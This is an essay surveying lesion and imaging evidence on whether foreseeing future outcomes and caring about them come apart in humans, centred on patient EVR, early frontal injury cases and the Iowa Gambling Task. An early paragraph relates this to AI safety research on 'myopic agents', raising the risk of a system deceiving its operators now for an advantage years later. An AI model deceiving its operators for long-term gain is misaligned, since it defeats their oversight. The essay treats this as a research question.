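# Biological evidence on whether modelling the future and caring about it come apart

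## What it would mean for foresight and concern to be separate

The question is whether a mind can predict the long-term results of its actions and give those results no weight. Healthy adults usually do both steps together. Somebody who pays into a pension has some idea of life at seventy with and without the money, and she weighs that against what the money would buy this weekend. People who call her far-sighted mean both that she predicts the future and that she cares about it. Brain damage sometimes separates the two, or appears to. Neurologists have described a patient, EVR, who could explain where a decision would lead after his frontal-lobe surgery but kept making ruinous ones. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) report in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* that another patient, K.C., could not imagine his own tomorrow but still traded present money against future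 money much as other people do.

AI researchers ask the same question about machines. A system that could forecast the distant effects of a policy or a drug would be useful, and it might be safer if those forecasts did not affect its own choices, because it would then have no incentive to deceive its operators today for an advantage years later. Researchers call a system a myopic agent if it gives no weight to outcomes beyond a short period, even those it can predict. They disagree about whether anyone can build a myopic agent that also forecasts well, and human patients are among the few existing cases available for comparison.

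Modelling the future means representing what is likely to happen, including what would follow from each available action. Caring about the future means giving those predicted outcomes weight in present choices. Someone could conceivably predict outcomes and be indifferent to all of them, but nobody can give weight to an outcome they do not represent at all. So if an injured patient seems to care about the future without modelling it, they must still be modelling it in some way, and the useful question is which kind of modelling the injury spared.

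### Kinds of foresight and kinds of concern

Psychologists distinguish two ways of modelling the future. Episodic future thinking is imagining a specific event in one's own future as a detailed scene, such as a party at home with guests in the kitchen and a cake that has not risen. Semantic knowledge of the future is knowing facts about what will or may happen without imagining a scene. For example, a woman may know that she will retire at 67 on a small pension but be unable to picture a single morning of her retirement.

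Irish, Eyre and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Substrates of Semantic Prospection*, tested episodic and semantic foresight in the same people. To test episodic foresight, they asked people what they would do tomorrow, for example, and gave one point each for an event, a place and a time. To test semantic foresight, they asked about public matters, such as the most important political events of the next ten years, and scored the answers for plausibility and detail. Fifteen people with Alzheimer's disease and fifteen with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, a disease that changes personality and conduct, did worse on both tests than twenty healthy people. Low episodic scores were associated with tissue loss in the right hippocampus and low semantic scores with tissue loss in the left, so the two kinds of foresight probably depend on some of the same brain mechanisms.

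Other patients show a sharper split. Irish and colleagues cite D.B., an amnesic patient who could barely remember a personal past or imagine a personal future but could still discuss what might happen in the wider world. They also cite a group with hippocampal damage who listed facts about the future as well as healthy people did, but added little when the experimenters asked for more. The distinction holds, but semantic foresight that looks intact may still lack detail.

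Patients who fail the episodic questions may also not have lost anything specific to time. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018), a review of lesion studies, describes people with hippocampal damage who could not imagine fictitious scenes either, even scenes not set at any particular time. This suggests a difficulty in building scenes, including future ones. The review *Time in mind* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether the brain activity seen during future thinking is specific to the future or occurs when imagining any new event.

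Imagining a future event vividly is different from predicting it. Cona, Santacesaria and Scarpazza (2023), in *Envisioning the future*, use a scheme that separates simulation (building a detailed mental image), prediction (estimating how likely something is), intention (setting a goal) and planning (working out the steps to it). Each of these can be episodic or semantic. A test that gives points for place and time mostly measures simulation, so someone could fail it badly and still predict quite accurately that spending the rent money will lead to eviction.

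Caring also has parts: felt anticipation, weight in choice and readiness to act. Felt anticipation is the dread or eagerness that comes before an expected outcome. Researchers usually look for a bodily sign of it, called an anticipatory response. For example, sweat raises the skin's electrical conductance, so a rise just before a likely loss suggests that the person is bracing for it. Weight in choice is how much a later outcome affects a decision. Readiness to act is whether the person will spend effort on the outcome they prefer. These parts need not agree. A man can dread the dentist and keep the appointment, or choose the larger, later payment on a questionnaire and never post the form to claim it. A person with psychopathy and a person left apathetic by a stroke may both seem not to care about tomorrow, but for different reasons, so a single test of "caring" could easily miss the problem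 in one of them.

### Measuring how much the future counts

Of the three, weight in choice has the most developed measure. The experimenter repeatedly offers a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, varying the sums and the wait. In an example from *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (2024), most people take €20 now over €21 in a month, but wait if the later sum is €200. The indifference point is somewhere in between, where the person has no preference and the two offers must be worth the same to them. *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* (2025) gives a typical procedure. The later sum stayed at $10, the wait ranged from nothing to a year, and a computer adjusted the immediate sum in 50-cent steps until it found the indifference point at each of five delays.

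Plotted against the wait, these points usually slope downward. The slope is delay discounting, the fall in a reward's present value as the wait for it grows. Researchers commonly describe it with a hyperbola:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here V is the present value, A the amount, D the delay and k the discount rate, which sets how steeply value falls with delay. For someone with k = 0.012 per day, the denominator for $100 arriving in 180 days is 1 + 0.012 × 180 = 3.16, so the $100 is worth about $32 now. For someone with k = 0.017, the denominator is 4.06 and the $100 is worth about $25. The delay that halves a reward's value is 1/k, or about 83 days for the first person and 59 for the second. Value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. At k = 0.012, the first month of delay reduces the value of the $100 by about $26, while going from 180 days to 360 reduces it by only another $13.

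A larger k means less weight on later rewards, but no finite k brings the weight to zero. So when a paper reports "steep discounting" in a group of patients, those patients still care about later money, but less than other people do.

Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues (2021), in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, found that the formula described some participants' choices poorly, especially those of patients with frontal damage who had been asked to imagine future events while choosing. Some of those patients' curves rose in places, as if a longer wait made the money worth more. A fitted k means little for such a curve, so they used the area under the discounting curve, which assumes no formula.

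*Reduced Sensitivity to Sooner Reward During Intertemporal Decision-Making Following Insula Damage* describes the calculation. Each delay is expressed as a fraction of the longest delay, and each value as a fraction of the full reward. Straight lines join the resulting points, and the measure is the total area of the trapezoids beneath them. Suppose somebody treats $100 in six months as worth $60 now, and $100 in a year as worth $40 now. The points are (0, 1), (0.5, 0.6) and (1, 0.4). The trapezoids have areas of 0.5 × (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.40 and 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25, for a total of 0.65. The total always lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller area means steeper discounting.

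The area under the discounting curve also has faults. *Temporal discounting when outcomes are experienced in the moment* warns that noisy answers can distort it badly. According to *An alternative approach to calculating Area‐Under‐the‐Curve (AUC) in delay discounting research*, it also gives long delays too much weight, because experimenters tend to space their delays increasingly far apart. With delays of 2, 60, 180 and 365 days, the gap between the last two takes up about half the horizontal axis.

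A deeper problem with both k and the area is that they don't show why someone chose the earlier reward. Somebody may take $20 today because next month matters little to them, which is a lack of concern, or because they doubt that the experimenter will pay next month, which is a forecast. *Four converging measures of temporal discounting and their relationships with intelligence* notes that some researchers similarly distinguish factors that lower the expected benefit of a later outcome from a plain preference for having the benefit now. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) likewise concludes that choices between earlier and later money depend partly on things other than time preference. This is a nuisance for economists, but it is more serious for anyone asking whether modelling and caring are separate, because the standard measure of caring partly reflects modelling,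 and a change in the discount rate alone doesn't show which of the two has changed.

### From damaged brains to separate abilities

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when an injury impairs one ability and leaves another intact. A single dissociation is weak evidence that the abilities are separate, because the impaired one may just be harder. A tired student will fail at calculus before she fails at addition, but that doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for addition.

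The remedy is to look for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability A and keeps B, while another loses B and keeps A. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the idea to the French physician Bouillaud in 1825 and its working definition to Teuber in 1955. In the textbook example, repeated in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (2023), damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it. A double dissociation between foresight and concern would require one patient who models the future but does not care about it, and another who cares about it but cannot model it, or cannot model it in the usual way.

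Even a double dissociation can mislead, partly because tasks differ in difficulty. Bates and colleagues imagine two patients who differ only in how much they have lost of one shared resource, such as attention. Scores on one task fall in step with the resource, while scores on another hold steady until about 30 percent of it has gone and then drop steeply. A patient who has lost 25 percent looks normal on the steady task and impaired on the other. A patient who has lost 70 percent can do worse on the steady task than on the other. Together the two patients show a double dissociation, even though both have lost the same resource. The same could happen with foresight and concern. Describing a future birthday in rich detail might suffer from the first loss of attention, while choosing between two sums of money might survive a good deal more. Unreliable tests add to the problem, since noise will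 make some patients' two scores differ by chance. A careful single-case study therefore checks, as *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* does, that the patient is worse than healthy people on the impaired task and that the gap between the patient's two scores is larger than the same gap in healthy people.

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, extends the objection with an example from food allergies. One person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. This doesn't imply that people digest the two foods with separate systems, since the processes are nearly the same and differ only in some small late step. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* similarly describes systematically knocking out parts of a simple electrical system, and argues that the resulting double dissociations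 typically fail to reveal how the system divides into modules.

Chater gives another example that bears more directly on amnesia. A person who injures their right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it. If the same person injured their legs instead, they could write sitting down but couldn't pick fruit. Both activities normally use the hand and the legs, and the double dissociation arises only because each activity has a back-up for a different injury. Similarly, an amnesic person who chooses patiently may be relying on known facts about money, where a healthy person would picture spending it. Those choices would then show that people can choose patiently without picturing scenes, but not that healthy people do so.

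Sample size is a more ordinary worry. In *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings*, Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues (2018) studied 360 stroke survivors, among whom damage to one patch of the left hemisphere explained 11 percent of the variation in a speech test. They then drew thousands of random samples of different sizes from the same people. With 30 patients, only about 37 percent of the samples gave a statistically significant result, and in those the damage seemed to explain 26 percent of the variation on average. Journals prefer significant results, so readers mostly see the inflated estimates. Ciaramelli and colleagues had only 12 patients with frontal damage. Such patients are rare, but estimates from groups that small should be treated as quite uncertain.

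Lesions also don't follow anatomical boundaries. The two regions that matter most for thinking about the future are the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, and it is involved in both valuing options and imagining events. The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, and people need it to remember personal events and imagine detailed scenes. McCormick and colleagues explain that three main bundles of fibres connect the two regions, so damage to either can also cut its links with the other. Ventromedial damage often comes from a burst blood vessel, and the metal clip used to stop the bleeding can rule out the MRI scan that would show how far the damage extends. In four of the 12 patients whom Ciaramelli and colleagues tested, the damage extended into the lateral prefrontal cortex,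 a region that many researchers associate with self-control.

*Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) tested how far lesion studies can misplace the cause of a deficit, using scans of 581 real strokes and simulated deficits. For each of some 90,000 points in the brain, the researchers labelled every patient with damage there "affected", then ran the standard analysis to see where it would place the cause. On average the analysis missed by 15.7 millimetres, enough to land in the wrong lobe. The errors followed the blood vessels, so adding more patients would not remove them. The 15.7-millimetre figure may not apply to research on ventromedial patients, which usually starts from a known lesion and doesn't search the whole brain for the cause. Damage to neighbouring areas is still a problem in that research.

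Scans of healthy people avoid the problem of stray damage and offer some independent support for a split. Cona and colleagues pooled 24 brain-imaging studies of future thinking, 27 of delay discounting and 19 of remembering to carry out intentions. They found no region that handles future-oriented thought in general. Imagining future events mainly engaged the default network, a set of regions active at rest and in inward-looking thought, while discounting mainly engaged the salience network, which includes the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. But Chater's objection applies to scans too, because two tasks can activate different regions and still rely on mostly the same mechanisms. The tasks also differ in ways that have little to do with caring, since people imagine an elaborate scene in one and choose between two sums of money on a screen in the other.

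Chater argues that even a single dissociation in a patient can still strongly constrain theories if a whole class of them cannot reproduce it. For example, several psychologists have proposed that people value later rewards by imagining themselves enjoying them. If that is the only way to value them, a person who cannot imagine any such scene should not wait for a larger sum. One well-tested patient who does wait is a problem for the theory, however the brain's functions are organised.

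## Patient EVR and the effects of ventromedial frontal damage

EVR is the best-known candidate for a person who models the future but gives it little weight. He was an accountant who had risen to run a company's finances. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, he also had a good marriage and two children who were doing well, and people in his community looked to him as a leader. At 35 he had an operation for a brain tumour, and within a few years he had lost his job, his savings and two marriages. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who studied him at the University of Iowa, published the case in 1985. Damasio retold it at greater length in *Descartes' Error* (1994), where he called the patient Elliot.

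### EVR before and after surgery

The tumour was a meningioma, a usually benign growth that starts in the membranes around the brain. It grew in the midline above the nasal cavities and pushed both frontal lobes upward. EVR had headaches, found it hard to concentrate and began leaving work for others to finish. The tumour was the size of a small orange by the time his doctors found it. Surgeons removed it along with the frontal tissue it had damaged.

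Later scans showed damage to the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes, roughly the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. On the right side, the injury had also destroyed the white matter beneath the cortex, and Damasio writes that much of the right frontal cortex could no longer function. EVR's damage was therefore mainly but not purely ventromedial. The areas for movement and language were intact.

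EVR went back to work after three months. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) reports that he later quit his job to join a building partnership with a former co-worker whom the company had fired, and lost everything he had invested. Several employers then dismissed him, mostly for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and his second marriage also failed. He moved in with his parents. Next, he planned to marry a socialite fourteen years older than him and have her back a business that would drive wealthy people around the country in a motor home. He also refused to throw things away, including six broken fans, five broken televisions and three bags of empty orange-juice cans.

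EVR understood each part of his work. When sorting a client's documents, he could read them and knew how to classify them, but he might stop at one interesting paper and spend the day on it, or spend the afternoon deciding whether to sort by date or by size. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) quotes the 1985 report on how he tried to choose a restaurant. He compared seating plans, menus and management for hours, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still couldn't decide.

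EVR's trouble choosing a restaurant complicates the usual reading of his case. It looks more like difficulty turning any comparison into a preference than indifference to the future in particular. The options he got stuck between were all only a few hours away, and a person who merely gave no weight to the future would have easily picked a place with good food and a free table.

Standard tests showed almost no impairment. Two years after the operation, EVR had a verbal IQ of 120 and a non-verbal IQ of 108, where the average is 100, and he scored 140 on a memory scale. He did just as well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Many patients with frontal damage stick to the old rule, but EVR completed all six rounds in only 70 cards. He also made sensible guesses at quantities he couldn't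 have known, another task that frontal patients often fail (one standard question is how many giraffes there are in New York City). A clinic that had seen him earlier concluded that he had no brain disorder and sent him for psychotherapy, which didn't help. The authorities refused him disability payments until Damasio explained that his failures had a neurological cause.

### Saver's five tasks

Somebody with a high IQ may still be unable to foresee what his actions will do to his life, so Eslinger began by asking EVR moral and financial questions. He asked, for example, whether EVR would steal if he needed cash and was almost certain to get away with it, and whether he would buy or sell a company's shares given their price over the past month. EVR's answers were much like those of the laboratory staff. Jeffrey Saver, a colleague of Damasio's, then tested him more systematically with five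 tasks, and Saver and Damasio published the results in 1991.

The first task measured how many options EVR could think of. Saver described four social predicaments, such as a person who has broken a spouse's flower pot and wants to prevent a quarrel. He asked what the person could do, then prompted for more answers with questions like "What else can he do?" EVR produced as many relevant solutions as the healthy comparison group, both before the prompts and in total.

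The next test measured whether EVR would think about consequences. It used four stories in which somebody is tempted to break a social rule, for example when a bank teller hands them too much money. EVR had to describe how each story might continue and what the tempted person would be thinking, and his score was the number of times he took consequences into account. He scored higher than the comparison group.

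In the third task he received the start and end of a story and had to supply the middle. In one story, for example, somebody moves to a new neighbourhood and later has many good friends there. His score was the number of effective steps he named across ten such stories. Damasio describes his performance as impeccable.

The fourth task was the closest to a test of prediction alone. In each of thirty trials, EVR looked at a cartoon of a social situation and chose which of three other cartoons showed the most likely outcome. He was right about as often as healthy people.

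The last task was a moral interview based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. The examiner asks questions such as whether a man should steal a drug to keep his wife from dying, and grades the justification rather than the verdict. Answers about punishment or personal gain rank lowest, those about other people's approval and the social order come next, and those about rights and the social contract rank highest. EVR scored between the fourth and fifth of five stages. Only about 11 percent of middle-class American men have reached the fifth stage by age 36.

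At the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, EVR smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

### What good answers leave open

The five tasks are good evidence that EVR still had the knowledge that social foresight requires. He knew what people could do in a difficult situation and how others would probably react, and he could retrieve that knowledge when a psychologist asked. Damasio concludes that the failure occurred late in the decision process, at or near the point of choosing.

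He also acknowledges the limits of the tasks. Only the moral interview required a choice. In real life, other people would respond to what EVR did, giving him a new problem with new options, but the situations in Saver's stories did not develop in this way. The stories also compressed long stretches of time into a few minutes and were presented almost entirely in words.

Other gaps matter more for the question of foresight. Saver chose each problem and presented it to EVR. Even the test of whether he would consider consequences began with a request to describe what might happen next, and nobody makes that request when a friend proposes a business deal. None of the tasks concerned EVR's own life or required him to estimate how likely an outcome was. The tasks show that he could model consequences when asked, but not that he did so unprompted in daily life, so he may have made some of his bad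 decisions without considering what would follow.

The building partnership is ambiguous in the same way. People who put their savings into a doomed business usually expect it to succeed. If EVR did too, he made a bad forecast, and the bankruptcy is no evidence that he didn't care about being poor. If he expected to lose the money and invested anyway, his investment is very strong evidence that he didn't care. Family and friends warned him that the business would fail, but the published accounts don't record whether he believed them.

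There is better evidence that his feelings had changed. Damasio talked with him for many hours and never saw sadness, impatience or frustration, even when EVR described the collapse of his own life. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown in one experiment, EVR volunteered that subjects which had once stirred strong emotion in him no longer produced any reaction. Damasio summarised his predicament as "to know but not to feel". Damasio suspected that without feeling EVR could not assign different values to different options, so they all looked about equally good. That would explain his difficulty choosing a restaurant. But Damasio also allowed that a subtle fault of working memory might have kept EVR from holding the options in mind steadily enough to choose between them. That would make EVR a poorer example of someone who models the future well and doesn't care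 about it.

### How typical EVR is

Damasio reports that he and his colleagues later studied twelve patients with similar damage, all of whom combined poor decisions with flat emotion. A wider survey by Schneider and Koenigs, *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2017), supports much of this picture. Recurring changes across patients include blunted emotion, irritability, poor decisions, inappropriate social behaviour, trouble pursuing goals and a lack of insight into these changes. EVR fits most of the list, though he was seldom irritable. The harm usually falls on the patients themselves, as Greene and Haidt (2002) note of EVR, who ruined his own finances rather than other people's.

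EVR's test results are less typical of ventromedial patients. He came up with options easily, but Schneider and Koenigs describe several later experiments in which groups of these patients struggled to do so. In one, the patients had to suggest ways out of awkward situations, such as facing an angry friend at a party or being unable to pay a restaurant bill, and they offered fewer valid solutions than the comparison groups. In another, they searched for an apartment, took longer than healthy people and still found fewer feasible choices. Part of these patients' failure therefore lies in modelling, since someone who can't think of a good option can't predict its consequences.

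Patients with ventromedial damage also have trouble reading other people. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 ventromedial patients with nine patients whose damage was higher and further to the side, and with 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial group was worse than the volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. A man who misses the unease on his partner's face is likely to mispredict what the partner does next, even if he answers questions about hypothetical partners well.

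Eye-tracking research that Schneider and Koenigs review suggests one reason. Patients with ventromedial damage look less at the eyes when they judge a face, and they judge better when told to look there. In this case at least, they keep some ability to interpret the face but have lost the tendency to seek out the relevant information. In healthy people, concern might help prompt this search, since we tend to watch what matters to us. If so, losing concern would gradually make a person's forecasts worse, even if the brain systems for forecasting were undamaged.

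The emotional changes are also less uniform than Damasio's twelve patients suggest. Several experiments found that ventromedial patients had weak skin-conductance responses to disturbing pictures. Among Vietnam veterans with penetrating head wounds, those with ventromedial damage had lower rates of depression and post-traumatic stress, and reported less sadness and guilt but as much fatigue and poor sleep as others. But Schneider and Koenigs also cite an experiment in which ventromedial patients responded normally to attempts to change their mood, and described themselves as more prone to negative feelings in general. Messimeris and colleagues add that such patients enjoyed winning money in a gambling task about as much as healthy people did, and had normal bodily responses to winning.

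To reconcile some of these findings, Antoine Bechara and Damasio have suggested that ventromedial damage weakens the emotional reaction to the thought of an event but spares the reaction to the event itself. A patient would be upset when he lost money but not when he considered losing it. Damasio's group looked for such a loss of felt anticipation using a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task.

Most patients with ventromedial damage do not seem as paralysed as EVR was outside the restaurants. Messimeris and colleagues find that the damage makes people's preferences less consistent, so that someone may prefer one snack on Monday and another on Tuesday, but the effects are small and the patients still decide readily. They read the evidence as showing that the region keeps preferences stable, while other regions can support much of the choosing. On this account, the typical patient still gives weight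 to outcomes, but those weights are less stable. Experiments on whether these patients discount later money more steeply have given mixed results.

The effects of brain damage also depend on its cause. A meningioma grows slowly, and Schneider and Koenigs point out that this gives the rest of the brain time to reorganise and take over some of the lost functions. EVR's excellent scores may partly reflect such compensation. If so, a sudden injury to the same tissue could have left him with poorer foresight.

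Even the old cases are disputed. K.M., a Canadian, injured both frontal lobes at sixteen and became violent and destructive. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of both lobes to treat the epilepsy that had followed the injury. Damasio lists him among the people whom frontal damage left unable to organise their future or hold a job. But Loring and Meador report that after the operation his IQ score rose from 83 to 94, his relatives thought he was his old self again, and he joined the army and later found work without difficulty. He didn't save for the future, but they point out that many people with intact frontal lobes don't either. They attribute his behaviour before the operation to diseased tissue that was disrupting the healthy brain around it. K.M.'s operation was not confined to the ventromedial region, so his case doesn't refute Damasio's account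 of EVR, but it does show that a large frontal lesion doesn't always ruin a person's life.

### Two people injured in infancy

EVR had 35 years to learn how the world works before he lost frontal tissue. Damasio's group later examined two adults who had lost theirs before they were 16 months old. Loring and Meador summarise their histories. Patient A, a 20-year-old woman, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, but when she was three her parents noticed that punishment had little effect on her. As a teenager she stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly and attacked people. She had a baby at 18 and was insensitive to its needs. Patient B, a 23-year-old man, had a right frontal tumour removed at three months. He was less disruptive at school than Patient A, but he grew up without much motivation, stole, lied for no obvious reason, sometimes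 assaulted people and neglected his child. Neither patient could keep a job or make realistic plans.

Both had ordinary intelligence, and their general knowledge, reading and arithmetic were within the normal range. But they did badly on the kinds of tests that EVR had passed. They came up with few ways to resolve a conflict between people and gave little thought to the social and emotional effects of a decision. In the moral interview they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do.

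So the adult patient could state the social knowledge that he failed to act on, while these two did not seem to have it at all. One explanation is that people need concern to acquire such knowledge but not to keep it. Most small children feel bad when they grab a toy, the other child cries, and a parent scolds them, and the feeling helps them remember the lesson. After thousands of similar episodes, they know how people react to theft and broken promises, and they can retain that knowledge even if an injury later dulls the feeling. A child who never minded the crying or the scolding would learn much less from the same episodes. Damasio's group suggested a similar mechanism, in which early damage disrupts the brain's handling of reward and punishment and so impairs any learning that depends on them.

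The comparison with language makes the idea more plausible. Children who lose the entire left cerebral cortex in infancy often have fairly mild language problems later, because other regions take over. Patients A and B showed no such recovery. Poor parenting is an unlikely explanation, since both grew up in stable, middle-class homes with siblings who turned out well.

Still, two people are a small basis for this conclusion, and their injuries differed. A had damage on both sides that included the ventromedial region, while B's damage was only on the right and extended over the inner and upper parts of the frontal lobe. The few similar cases include J.P., a man born with severe damage to both frontal lobes, who lied, stole cars and was expelled from school despite average intelligence. Schneider and Koenigs also describe a 2014 experiment by Taber-Thomas and colleagues, in which people with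 early ventromedial damage were more willing than those injured as adults to endorse violent acts for selfish ends. This adds to the evidence that early damage harms moral judgement more than adult damage does, but it doesn't show that a lack of concern is the reason.

Wider developmental harm could be the reason instead. Both patients failed the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead, and A also did very badly on the card-sorting test that EVR found easy. Neither task involves other people's feelings. Perhaps the early injuries left both patients generally poor at planning and at learning from feedback, and their social ignorance was one result among several. That ignorance may also have made itself worse, because a child without friends who spends her adolescence in treatment centres has fewer chances to learn how friendships work. It is even possible that the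 ignorance caused the lack of guilt, since someone who never learned that an act hurts people has no reason to feel guilty about it.

These were also tests of social and moral reasoning, not forecasting. When asked about moral dilemmas, A talked about avoiding punishment, so she understood that punishment follows from wrongdoing. Yet actual punishment had barely affected her behaviour since she was three. This suggests that she had some foresight but that it did not guide her behaviour.

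If the learning explanation is right, it probably covers only part of what people know about the future. A girl who doesn't mind what happens to her can still read that tenants who stop paying rent get evicted, and A's school results suggest that she could have learned and repeated such a fact. She would find it harder to learn how long a particular friend will put up with being lied to, because nobody writes that down and most people find out by caring whether the friend comes back.

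## The Iowa Gambling Task: knowing which choice is worse and still making it

EVR could describe consequences when a psychologist asked him to, but he didn't experience the consequences of his own choices in any of Saver's tasks. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game in which players do. The player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and four decks that look the same, and turns over one card at a time from any deck. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty, which the player discovers only after turning them over. The aim is to make as much profit as possible, and nobody tells the player how the decks differ or that the game will stop after 100 cards.

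| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties per ten cards | Pattern of penalties | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,250 | frequent, smaller | loss of $250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 | rare, very large | loss of $250 |
| C | $50 | $250 | frequent, small | gain of $250 |
| D | $50 | $250 | rare, larger | gain of $250 |

On average, a card from A or B costs the player $25 and a card from C or D earns $25. Eighty cards from the bad decks would use up the whole loan. Players can't work out these averages exactly as they go. Bechara and colleagues asked some healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and even they could not give net figures for the decks. They had to rely on a rough sense of which decks were risky.

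The 44 healthy players in the main experiment tried all four decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D, returning only occasionally. EVR and six other people with ventromedial damage began the same way but kept going back to A and B, the bad decks, and took more cards from them than from C and D. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain, several of whom had poor memories, played as well as the healthy group.

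Age may have contributed a little to the patients' poor results. The six patients were between 43 and 84, and the Iowa group later found that people over 64 tend to do worse at the game. But in the 1994 experiment age had no significant effect within either group, and the gap between patients and healthy players was very large.

EVR played again a month later, the day after that, and again after six months. He never improved, while healthy people who repeated the game did. His memory was excellent, so he presumably remembered from one day to the next that some of the decks had cost him a lot of money.

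### Three explanations and a reversed game

Bechara and colleagues considered three reasons why the patients might prefer the losing decks. The patients might crave rewards so much that no later penalty could outweigh them. They might be insensitive to penalties. Or they might be insensitive to future consequences of any kind and choose according to the immediate ones.

To choose between these explanations, the researchers reversed the game, so that the penalty was immediate and the reward came later. Someone who craved rewards or ignored penalties should have accepted the immediate penalty to get the larger reward. Instead, the immediate penalty influenced the patients more than the delayed reward did. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, a recent review, adds that healthy players of the reversed game shifted towards the good decks and the patients did not. Bechara and colleagues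 concluded that the third explanation was right, and called the condition "myopia" for the future.

The researchers thought the patients could still foresee consequences, since EVR had done so well on Saver's tasks. Like Damasio in EVR's case, they suggested that the cause could be either a fault of working memory or a lack of feeling that leaves the options without value. If it is the lack of feeling, ventromedial patients still model the future but no longer give it weight.

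### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio calls the missing step a somatic marker, from the Greek word for body. According to his hypothesis, people learn to associate types of situation with the bodily feelings that followed them in the past. Suppose a woman once lent money to a charming acquaintance who never repaid her. When another charming acquaintance asks for a loan, she remembers what happened and also faintly feels the unpleasantness that followed the first loan. The feeling marks the option as bad, and she may reject it before doing any calculation. Damasio compares a negative marker to an alarm bell. Positive markers draw people towards an option.

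On this account, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores the links between situations and feelings. Someone who loses it can still recall that the first loan went badly and predict that the second might too, but the prediction comes without the feeling. Markers needn't be conscious. Damasio also allows that the brain can sometimes simulate the bodily state without involving the body, which makes the hypothesis harder to test because such a marker might not produce a skin response.

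In 1996 the Iowa group looked for markers by recording skin conductance while 7 ventromedial patients and 12 healthy people played the card game. They measured the response in the five seconds before each card, while the player was deciding, and in the five seconds or so after it, when the player had just won or lost. Both groups reacted to wins and losses. As the game went on, the healthy players also began to respond before they chose, and more strongly before taking a card from a bad deck. The patients never developed these anticipatory responses.

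The patients reacted normally to wins and losses, which shows that their skin could respond and that losing play money had some effect on them. They lacked a response to a loss that had not happened yet, as Bechara and Damasio's account of ventromedial damage would predict.

*Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function* (Fellows, 2007) describes an experiment on regret that suggests the same thing. Ventromedial patients were as disappointed as other people when a gamble lost. Healthy people felt even worse, and had larger skin responses, when they learned that the gamble they had turned down would have won. That news had no effect on the patients, who apparently did not care about what might have happened.

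Anticipatory responses don't guarantee good choices, so the link between the two is weaker than the 1996 result suggests. Some healthy people who describe themselves as risk-takers also choose mostly from the bad decks. The Iowa group found that these people do respond before choosing, though often slightly less to the bad decks than to the good ones.

### What players could say about the decks

The 1996 experiment did not establish whether the patients knew which decks were bad. If they didn't, their choices and their lack of anticipatory skin responses would be unsurprising. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) therefore paused the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask each player to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it.

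Healthy players typically had no idea at first, formed a hunch about the decks around the 50th card, and could explain which ones were good and bad around the 80th. According to the Iowa group, players began to respond before risky choices, and to prefer the good decks, before they could report even a hunch. Some played well but could never fully explain the decks.

By contrast, some of the patients worked out which decks were bad, said so, and went on choosing them, still without any anticipatory response. This is the most direct laboratory evidence that someone can know a choice is worse without that knowledge changing what they choose, but it comes from very few people. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, describe them only as "several" patients, and the Iowa group's samples were small. The group concluded that knowledge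 of a situation is not enough for good decisions without help from emotional signals, and that people can make good decisions without that knowledge.

### What healthy players know

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa group's questions were too vague. People asked to say "all you know" often leave out what they are unsure of or what the question doesn't bring to mind. So they had 20 students play the game and answer specific questions at the same points in the game. The students rated each deck, estimated its average result, and named the deck they would pick if they had to stay with one for the rest of the game. They also estimated each deck's reward, how many cards in ten carried a loss, and the average loss.

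From the last three answers, Maia and McClelland calculated what a student should expect from a deck:

expected result = reward − (cards with a loss in ten ÷ 10) × average loss

A student who thought that deck B paid $100 a card and lost $1,250 on one card in ten would correctly calculate an average loss of $25 a card ($100 − 0.1 × $1,250 = −$25).

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice, counting a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had done best for that player so far. The order of the cards is fixed, and decks A and B are ahead early in the game, so a player who prefers them at that point is following the evidence.

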